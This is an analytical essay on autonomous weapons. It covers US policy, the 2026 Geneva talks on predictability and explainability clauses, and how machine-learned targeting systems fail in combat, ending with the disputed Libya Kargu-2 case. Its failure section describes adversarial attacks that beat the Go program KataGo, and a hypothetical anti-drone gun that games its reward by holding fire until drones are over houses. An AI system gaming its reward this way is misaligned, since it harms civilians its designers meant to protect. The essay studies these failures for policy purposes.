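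Punishment matters because it deters soldiers and expresses blame, but punishing a machine would do neither. The proposed answer is to hold the machine's handler responsible, as with a dog. This is fair only if the handler could have foreseen the danger. Someone who has spent months trying to make a system fail is much better placed to foresee it than an officer who received the system last week, so the proposal would narrow the responsibility gap in armies that paid for such training.

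The last difference is the most serious. Wood concedes that a single failure can spread across many networked weapons, whereas a dog that panics endangers only the few people near it. The suggested remedy is to tie the machines even more closely to their handlers, with each handler looking after one system or a small linked group. But armies want autonomous weapons partly so that one person can run a great many, and this remedy would remove much of that advantage.

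The comparison with dogs refutes the claim that nobody can responsibly use an agent whose reasons are hidden, but it gives much less support for using the weapons now in dispute. Dogs work close to their handlers and can do limited damage, unlike a system that chooses targets for a missile thirty kilometres away.

### American policy in late 2026

The United States has long judged autonomous weapons mainly by testing and command responsibility, with some requirements for transparency. Its main policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban autonomous weapons as a class, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target.

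The Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises the main safeguards. A weapon must keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. It must be robust enough to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failure. A system must also go through testing again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates, which leaves little room for weapons that learn during an attack.

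Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Some types are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the process in cases of "urgent military need". After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had earlier said no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, but that later statements were more ambiguous. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. Congress has since passed a law requiring that it be notified of any waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

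On transparency, the directive incorporates the department's 2020 AI principles. The traceability principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The department's methods, data sources and design documents must also be open to audit. These rules do not entitle an operator to a reason for each shot. They fit Wood's division of labour fairly well, since engineers and reviewers may need more insight than the soldier who launches the weapon.

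The policy is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department, now called the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability means that a system performs as required under given conditions, and robustness means that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones it was not intended for. Controllability means that people can monitor the system and its outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum requires testing and evaluation but does not mention explainability, so it is closer to a pure performance standard than the 2023 directive is.

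Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the policy rewrite. He asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned in the letter of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that a host country would expel American forces.

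The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules, although a newer version may have replaced it. Congress has been working on its own rules. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

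The Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these machines. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations. The command's approved mission includes rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

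### Would more accurate weapons spare civilians?

The humanitarian argument for judging weapons by performance is that if machines can tell soldiers from civilians better than people can, refusing to use them leads to more deaths. The White House memorandum says that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

This is plausible. Machines don't panic, tire or take revenge. An army risks no crew when it sends a drone, so it can program the drone to wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier might shoot. It can also raise the recognition score required before the weapon fires, which would spare more civilians but let more enemy vehicles escape. Wood assumes that armies make this last choice in good faith, but an army under pressure may choose differently.

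The evidence is thin, and the memorandum offers no figures. The Vincennes case shows that people under stress can kill hundreds of civilians by mistake, but that crew was using an advanced combat system and trusted it too much. The Patriot battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 is an example on the other side. Single disasters cannot show which kind of weapon does less harm overall. To compare them, researchers would need to know how many civilians each kind harms per military target destroyed, in similar places and against similar enemies. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its directive or to which weapons, so outsiders would struggle to make this comparison.

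A recogniser's accuracy in tests is a poor substitute for its performance in use, which also depends on the mix of vehicles it meets. Suppose a weapon attacks every vehicle its recogniser classifies as military, and the recogniser classifies 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian vehicles correctly. If the weapon meets 1,000 vehicles near the front and 900 are military, it will attack about 891 military vehicles and 1 civilian one. If it meets 1,000 on a highway and only 10 are military, it will attack about 10 of each, so half of the vehicles it attacks will be civilian.

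Averages also don't show whether each attack was lawful or how many attacks took place. The law applies to each attack, so an army cannot excuse an unlawful strike on a bus by pointing to its good record elsewhere. And cheap, accurate weapons may lead armies to attack more often. If the harm from each strike fell by half but the number of strikes tripled, total civilian harm would rise by 50%.

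## The case for conditions on use, and what the Geneva talks kept and deleted

Some would judge each use of an adaptive weapon separately, rather than ban opaque weapons or rely on test scores alone. They would let an army use the weapon if the army's personnel can predict and understand it well enough for the task. Otherwise, the army would have to narrow the task.

### How much is enough

In a UNIDIR study, Holland Michel favours levels of predictability and understandability that are "appropriate" to the task, the surroundings and the harm a failure could do, rather than one level for every weapon. If an underwater survey drone unpredictably goes astray once in 50 dives, the navy loses a drone, but a loitering munition that does so once in 50 flights over a town may kill civilians.

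Taddeo, Ziosi, Tsamados and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security: The Predictability Problem*, suggest setting the level with a principle from industrial safety, which is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The risk they mean is that people cannot foresee a system's results when they deploy it, even if those results turn out to be correct. In British workplaces, the principle rules out some risks whatever the benefit. Below that limit, a firm must keep adding precautions until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. For a weapon, the precautions might be more trials, a smaller search area or a shorter flight.

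The principle is harder to apply in war. Deciding whether another precaution is worth taking requires an estimate of the risk, and failures that nobody has imagined are the hardest to estimate. An inspector can also close a factory, whereas the civilians at risk from a weapon often live in another country and have no say in what counts as practicable.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets conditions on the use of AI. Its principles call for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" and have "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing within those use cases throughout a system's life. People must also be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The rule on use cases probably matters most for machine-learned software, because approval to recognise convoys in a desert would not cover use in a city. But the principles are not legally binding,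 and they do not specify how understandable a weapon must be.

On this approach, explanation tools could make more weapons lawful to use. If an attack is unlawful because the commander doesn't know what triggers the weapon, a tool that identifies the trigger removes that obstacle without changing the weapon. Suppose reviewers know that a recogniser sometimes mistakes civilian vans for radar vehicles, but not when. They might refuse to approve it. If a tool shows them that the recogniser reacts to dishes on roofs, they can approve it for areas without television crews. But if the tool is wrong about the dishes, they will have approved the recogniser for areas where it could still mistake civilian vans for radar vehicles.

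Critics can object that an army that wants a weapon will interpret "appropriate" to suit itself. Supporters can answer that the law of war already depends on such words, since it requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" harm, and that armies train officers in both. But courts, military manuals and decades of argument have partly defined those words. Nobody has yet done the same for predictability, though the diplomats in Geneva had a chance to start.

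### The drafts before September 2026

From 2024 until its last session in September 2026, the GGE on LAWS worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair kept revising. The December 2025 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also included conditions that states "should" meet, a weaker word than "must". States should limit a weapon's types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

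The condition on mission parameters covers only what the weapon may attack and where, not everything it might learn. If a crew sent a munition to attack tracked vehicles in one valley for two hours, it could adjust its flight to the wind, but it could not add lorries to its targets or move on to the next town. The condition would have ruled out the kind of online learning that most worries the ICRC and Moyes, probably with little disadvantage to armies.

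The December draft also called for states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, but it did not use the words "predictable" or "explainable". Both words had been in earlier drafts and came back in 2026. By June, the text called for weapons whose operation is adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21.

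In its August working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep both this clause and the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that together they implement the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also wanted to restore a condition from December that confined these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A tank, unlike a requisitioned lorry, is very unlikely to have become a civilian object by the time the weapon strikes.

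The ICRC nevertheless considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were also ready to negotiate from it. They included 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the total, but the GGE needed the consent of every party.

The table follows six clauses to the report that the group adopted, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

| Clause | December 2025 | Draft of 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
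|---|---|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" | Present | Present | Absent, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Present | Present, reworded | Absent, according to Hankyoreh 21, but see below |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent | All but "explainable" | All four absent, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
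| New review after major modifications | Present | Present | Absent, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| No making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Present | Removed by the chair | Absent |
| Capabilities and effects that people understand | Present | Changed to "can be understood" | Kept for use and effects, according to the chair |

### The dispute over four words

Most of the public argument is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts made by speech recognition. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the disputed terms "the abilities". Over the summer he had removed "adequately" because delegations found it ambiguous, and extended the clause to require that a weapon's effects be predictable, as well as its operation.

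On 2 September several delegations objected that the words were unclear. Russia said it did not know what they meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but not "explainable" or "traceable", arguing that the latter two are not IHL terms, that states interpret them differently, and that nobody knows what weapon designers would have to do to meet them. Israel also wanted those two words removed, and feared that requiring predictable effects would imply more certainty than the law requires. China asked to delete everything except "reliable", arguing that national circumstances differ and that international rules should not intrude too far into domestic affairs.

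The United States objected on more basic grounds that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It proposed a clause on testing weapons for reliability, tied to the rules on attack. This position is close to the performance view.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause. It argued that before an attack, people have to judge from the anticipated effects whether the attack will be lawful. They can do this only if they can predict what the weapon will do and it is reliable enough to do it consistently. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to find out what happened and who is accountable. Italy argued that traceability and explainability also help prevent unintended attacks, because people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can find and correct its biases.

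Norway pointed out that the clause was only a recommendation, so it would not have bound its opponents. They may have expected it to become binding later, since the document was meant to supply the elements of a future instrument. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts so that later negotiators could use them.

The University of Nottingham, which attended as an observer, proposed definitions the following afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript:

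- Traceability means recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- Reliability is the probability that the weapon and its anticipated effects are as they should be.
- Predictability means reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use".
- Explainability means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under the same conditions.

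The university's representative added that engineers and regulators already use these terms, and that some binding laws contain them. By then the chair had removed "explainable" from that morning's draft.

These definitions largely resolve the complaint that the words have no clear meaning, but they don't specify how much of each quality a weapon needs. For example, they don't establish whether a recogniser is predictable if users can anticipate nine in ten of its mistakes. They also cover only foreseeable conditions, while critics of weapons that use machine learning worry most about conditions that nobody foresaw. The definition of explainability is also undemanding, since a crew might meet it by knowing how the weapon behaves around different vehicles, without knowing why it classified a particular van as a tank.

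On both days, Türkiye raised the question of how predictable a system must be. It said absolute predictability is "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, even one with a human operator. It asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". France wanted the same, because total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. Australia, Singapore and Japan agreed with France, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September. Britain asked for "sufficiently". It would have kept "explainable" but dropped "traceable", which it thought people might misread as meaning that a strike could be traced to a responsible person.

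Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability, which it agreed nobody could achieve, and that it would consider any qualifier. Norway thought no good-faith reader would take the clause to demand certainty, but it could accept a qualifier too. Israel itself had proposed "sufficiently predictable and reliable", and India had offered to work on the words "predictable" and "reliable". There was little real disagreement on this point, and a shorter clause with just those two words looked achievable.

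But on 3 September the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole clause, though it was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel supported deletion. Delegations did much of their remaining negotiating in closed meetings. According to Hankyoreh 21, none of the four words appears in the adopted report.

### The word "anticipated"

The prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit was a stronger clause because it was not phrased as a recommendation. Israel wanted to remove "anticipated" and keep "limited", citing Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Israel argued that attackers must make reasonable efforts to assess, from the information they have, the expected harm. They do not have to show that they can anticipate a weapon's effects before they may use it, in Israel's view, because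 unexpected things often happen in battle.

The United States objected instead that the clause was unclear and duplicated another one, which allowed the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with IHL. This is hard to reconcile with Israel's objection, because a clause that only repeated existing law could not also create a new legal standard.

Austria found the objections hard to understand. It said that the clause had long been in the text, that no delegation had questioned it, and that it fully reflected existing law. Its claim that no delegation had questioned the clause seems too strong, because Israel and the United States both said they had raised their concerns before. On the law, Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for instance when assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict and anticipate a weapon's effects.

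Israel is right that "anticipated" is not in the passage of Article 51 about limiting effects. But an attacker can hardly limit effects that nobody has anticipated, and the rule on proportionality already requires attackers to weigh the harm they expect. Read strictly, the word could add more to the law, but the phrase "as required by IHL" suggested a milder reading that would add little. A short note saying so might have met Israel's concern, but the whole clause was deleted, according to Hankyoreh 21.

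### What the adopted report keeps

The transcripts support most of the magazine's account but raise a doubt about one deletion. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the morning of 3 September that he had removed the clause on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. The next day, the paragraph number Türkiye gave for legal reviews was one lower than in that draft, so an earlier paragraph had probably been deleted by then. This would be consistent with the deletion of the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit.

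It is unclear whether the clause on mission parameters was deleted. In the same statement, in the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye said it understood that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. So the clause, or something like it, was apparently still in the text a few hours before the group met to adopt the report. Either the delegations cut it that evening, or Hankyoreh 21 counts a rewording as a deletion.

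The report still contains more general conditions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair listed a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility when he presented the report a week later. The measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The December draft had asked states to ensure that people understand them, but the chair changed this because understanding is difficult to ensure. Under a literal reading, a weapon would satisfy the new wording if some engineer could understand it, even if the commander who launches it does not.

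Earlier drafts also required "human judgement and control", which the adopted report changed to "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision, for example by calling off an attack. The University of Nottingham objected that "human" no longer applies to "control" in the new order, and wanted it restored.

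Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued in a proposal on 2 September that the four deleted words mattered less than the duties behind them, most of which the draft already contained elsewhere. They found predictability in the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate, reliability in the clauses on testing and biased data, and explainability in the requirement of understanding. The draft covered traceability almost nowhere else, so they suggested a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

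If Hankyoreh 21 is right, the main passage on predictability has also been deleted, and explainability remains only in the weaker form of "can be understood". The deletion of traceability is the hardest to justify on technical grounds, because engineers have long known how to record what a machine does, as flight recorders do, while nobody knows how to make a large neural network fully explainable. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks in Geneva, told the magazine that it will now be harder to trace what went wrong after an accident.

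IHL still forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the adopted report reaffirms that IHL applies, so the deletions do not make unpredictable weapons lawful. They did remove an agreed statement of what those general rules require of a weapon that learns. An army that wants to use such a weapon can still adopt Israel's interpretation of the rules, even if its critics prefer the ICRC's.

### The Review Conference

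The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September and recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse it and decide how to continue. States that joined the consensus still disagreed about its purpose. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty and warned that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide the forms of human control for itself. Türkiye had already put on record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

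The November decision required the experts to elaborate an instrument during 2027 and 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding, so neither side got what it wanted. Supporters of a treaty have enough votes to win in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 it passed resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, but its resolutions do not bind states.

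Delegations in Geneva can propose the deleted clauses again. Germany said before the report's adoption that it still regards the rules on making and transferring weapons as an integral part of future negotiations, and Ireland said that the list of elements was not exhaustive. "Predictable" and "reliable" probably have the best chance of returning, since India and Israel were both prepared to accept them in some form. To restore them, supporters would have to persuade the United States and China, and agree on how predictable a weapon must be.

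## Why a learned system can behave differently in combat than in tests

The argument for a ban depends on the factual claim that some learned weapons will do things in combat that nobody had reason to expect from their tests. This can happen because conditions change, the software learned the wrong cue, an enemy interferes with what the sensors pick up, the designers rewarded the wrong thing, or the software kept learning after the tests. Freezing the software prevents only the last of these.

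### Unfamiliar conditions

Training lowers a network's average loss on the pictures its makers collected, but guarantees nothing about other pictures. The error rate that testers measure is also an average, weighted by how often each condition comes up:

error rate = Σ (share of encounters in condition c) × (error rate in condition c)

Suppose a recogniser misidentifies 1% of vehicles in clear air and 40% in fog. If 5% of the test pictures show fog, it will get about 3% wrong in tests. In a month when 60% of encounters happen in fog, it will get about 24% wrong. The software has not changed since testing, so the difference comes entirely from the change in conditions, which is called distribution shift. An army that had recorded the two error rates separately could have calculated this in advance, but it could not have done the same for dust if nobody had tested the recogniser in dust.

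It is risky to predict how a learned system will perform in one condition from how it performed in a similar one. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three search-and-rescue programs that find people in drone pictures, using two sets of pictures with simulated smoke, dust, rain and darkness added. Smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but one program found 39% of the people in one and 6% in the other. On one set, rain reduced the number of people the programs found by at most 11% compared with clear conditions. In a simulated dim dusk, they found nobody in either set. In 300 real night pictures containing 759 people, there were two successful detections.

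These failures also produced no warning, because the program's output is the same when it misses everyone in a picture as when the picture shows empty ground. A weapon that relied on such a program to hold fire near civilians would receive no signal that the program had missed them.

Armies can use thermal cameras at night, but a detector trained on thermal footage can still fail on footage from another source. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that a drone detector scored 0.747 out of 1 on thermal footage from the collection it was trained on, 0.751 on a second collection and 0.010 on a third. Part of the drop occurred because the third collection was harder, since even a detector trained on it scored only 0.418.

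A classifier's accuracy on military vehicles can also vary widely from one video to the next. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. It got 81% right in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, a variation the researchers attribute to video quality. They had not trained the classifier on these vehicles, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurate a weapon would be.

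Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from European research institutes and defence companies, tested publicly available detectors on footage from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The best detector reached an average precision of about 30%, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms (*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). Some of the low scores came from harmless errors, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel. The group concluded that military recognition systems still need training on military footage. Weapon makers presumably do this, but they cannot collect footage of future battles.

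Engineers can recover some of the loss. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used image-generating models to adapt vehicle detectors to new places. The adapted detectors outperformed those trained only in the old place by 4–23%. This is useful to an army that knows where it will fight. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines another approach for drones, which is to monitor deployed software for signs that its inputs no longer resemble its training data. A weapon with such a monitor could break off its attack if the monitor detected the change quickly enough.

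### The wrong cue

An image-recognition network may mistake lorries in snow for rocket launchers because most of its training pictures of launchers had snow in them. During training, the network could lower its loss by raising the "rocket launcher" score whenever the ground was white. This may work about as well as learning the shape of a launcher, and training can reinforce either cue, regardless of which one the engineers intended. If few test pictures show lorries in snow, the network will still score well on the test.

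Radar recognisers can also use the background to identify a target. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested them on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks get about 99% right. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The training and test images share the same ground, and researchers have known since 2004 that recognisers can exploit this.

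This experiment shows that the ground alone can be enough to work out the answer, but not that a network given the whole image relies on it. Shaya's test comes closer to showing that, using a newer collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several places. A network trained on two simple scenes got 96.8% right on new images of those scenes, but 22.8% right in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya gave a network only a square around each vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

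Even with most of the background gone, accuracy fell from 94.7% in the familiar scenes to 30.8% in the new ones, so the background was not the main problem. Some misleading ground may have remained, because the squares were larger than most of the vehicles, but the network had evidently also learned things about the vehicles themselves that did not carry over to the new scenes. A weapon might do better, because telling a tank from a bus is easier than telling 40 types of civilian vehicle apart.

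Training on more radar data did not stop the network from using the background. Shaya repeated the tests with a network that had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 99.1% on the ordinary MSTAR test, the same as a network that had first trained on photographs. With the vehicles blanked out, it scored 79.2%, about six points more than the other network. An official who saw only the two ordinary scores could not tell that one network was better at exploiting the background.

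Adding training images of some vehicle types from a new angle can make a network worse at recognising other types from that angle. Shaya tested vehicles from an angle 45 degrees away from the nearest training angle. When the network had no training images from the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When it had them for most vehicle types, accuracy on the missing types fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of those vehicles to types it had seen from that angle. If an army collected new overhead images of enemy vehicles but not of civilian ones, the same effect could make its recogniser more likely to mistake a civilian van for a target.

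### An enemy who looks for mistakes

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists decoys, jamming and false signals among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Armies have long used such methods. Learned software makes a new kind of deception possible, because an opponent can use a computer to search for inputs that the software gets wrong, including some that would not fool a person.

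Ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a learned system will perform against an enemy trying to fool it. If a recogniser gets 1% of test pictures wrong, that error rate applies to pictures that weren't chosen to fool it. An enemy who learns what the misread pictures have in common can try to reproduce those features every time.

The best-known controlled evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

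The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, they trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that each move could take over an hour on a home computer. The same attacker lost to human amateurs.

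In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. A rule that lets a weapon fire only when its recogniser is very confident would not help against this sort of mistake.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker then won none of 50 games in one test, but after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo trained on these positions.

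Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won up to 92% of games.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program usually beat all but the latest of the attackers from earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games with less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender.
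- **A different type of neural network.** This too lost to ring attacks.

These defences did make some attacks harder to carry out, and the researchers think a substantially different design may make a Go program robust. They had expected Go to be a favourable case because the program was far better than any person and its opponent could only make legal moves. An enemy in war has many more options than an opponent in Go.

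The ring attacker needed a copy of KataGo to practise on and the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics chip. It won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs that it had never practised on. An enemy using automated methods without access to a weapon's software might do no better. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games online against a highly ranked KataGo program.

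If an enemy captures a working munition, freezing the software becomes a disadvantage, because any trick that works on that munition will work on all the others until the army retrains them.

### Rewards that leave something out

A reward can fail to capture what its designers wanted. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train an automatic gun to protect a fuel depot from drones. In the simulator, the gun earns 10 points for each drone it shoots down and loses 1 point for each burst it fires. At long range it needs four bursts on average to hit a drone, so each drone is worth about 6 points. At close range it needs slightly more than one burst, so each drone is worth nearly 9 points, and the gun learns to wait until drones are close before firing.

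On the test range, letting drones come close before firing looks like excellent shooting that saves ammunition. But the real depot has houses along its fence, and the gun lets armed drones fly over them before it fires, dropping wreckage and stray rounds on the people below. The designers would have wanted to avoid this, but the reward did not account for houses and the simulator did not contain any.

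In this example, the gun behaves the same way in combat as it did in tests. It is technically predictable, but its effects come as a surprise because the testers measured only what the gun was rewarded for. They would have to measure something else, such as where the wreckage landed, to discover the problem. Freezing the software would not correct the behavior, because the gun has already learned it.

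### Software that keeps learning

Online learning can leave a weapon running software that nobody has tested, and its updates can reinforce its own mistakes. Nobody labels the weapon's pictures in the field, so it has to label them itself. Suppose it treats every vehicle it attacks as a confirmed tank. If it attacks a lorry by mistake, the lorry becomes an example of a tank, and the next lorry gets a higher score for being one. An enemy could exploit this by feeding it misleading examples. Copies of the weapon would also come to behave differently as they flew different missions, so a crew's experience with one would be a poor guide to the next.

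Ordinary retraining can improve a system in one setting and make it worse in another. Liezenga and colleagues retrained one detector on civilian drone footage. Its score on military footage rose from 17.5% to 27.1% when the footage was shot from the air, but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% when it was shot from the ground. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their programs on moderately dark pictures, the programs did somewhat better in deeper simulated darkness but worse in other conditions, and the improvement did not carry over to real night pictures.

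Such side effects can be hard to see in a headline score. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, took a general-purpose classifier that recognised 55.6% of clear pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. Retraining only its final layer raised this to 88.0%. They then covered more and more of each picture with simulated snow. Averaged over all amounts of snow, the original classifier kept 54% of its clear-weather accuracy and the retrained one kept 36%. Their average accuracies in snow were therefore roughly 30% and 32%, so the retrained classifier's lead shrank from 32 points to about 2.

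Engineers made all of these changes in a laboratory, where they could measure the damage before anyone used the result. An army can do the same if it retrains frozen software between missions, but not if a weapon updates itself on the way to a target. Such online learning might help a weapon adapt to fog or an enemy's trick, but retraining between missions offers much of this benefit with a short delay.

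### What happened in Libya

The experiments used research software, and evidence from combat would be more convincing. The most cited case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises machine learning that works against vehicles and people.

In 2020, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It said these autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. It also listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons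 Turkey had transferred to Libya in breach of an arms embargo.

The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked a person by itself. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit the convoys and troops. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but the panel did not say whether any attack took place without one. The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

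Later accounts often went further. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". It also quoted the panel's phrase without the word "remotely", which may only mean "from a distance" but could also suggest an operator. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* likewise said the panel had claimed that Kargu-2 drones struck a retreating column.

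Even a sceptical article in The Verge, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints as teaching material, applies the panel's words "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, which seems to be a misreading. The words come directly after a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems, and the rest of the sentence is about how crews used those systems, so the "casualties" were almost certainly Pantsirs.

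If a Kargu-2 did hunt down soldiers without an operator, then somebody has used an autonomous weapon against people, which matters for the dignity objection. But this would not show that the weapon was unpredictable, because the panel described it as doing what its users had programmed it to do. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* points out that the panel also did not say whether anyone had used it unlawfully.

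Better evidence will be hard to get. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. The difference is in the software, and a munition that explodes destroys much of the evidence. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it even harder to link a death to any one weapon.

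Armies have records that could answer some questions about how learned systems behave in combat, but they seldom publish them. Calculating an error rate requires the number of launches and the number of mistakes, and outsiders usually know neither. When a mistake does become public, observers may not recognize it as a software failure, because they can mistake an autonomous strike on a bus for operator error or the result of bad intelligence. Manufacturers also have a reason to advertise autonomous features that their customers may never have switched on.

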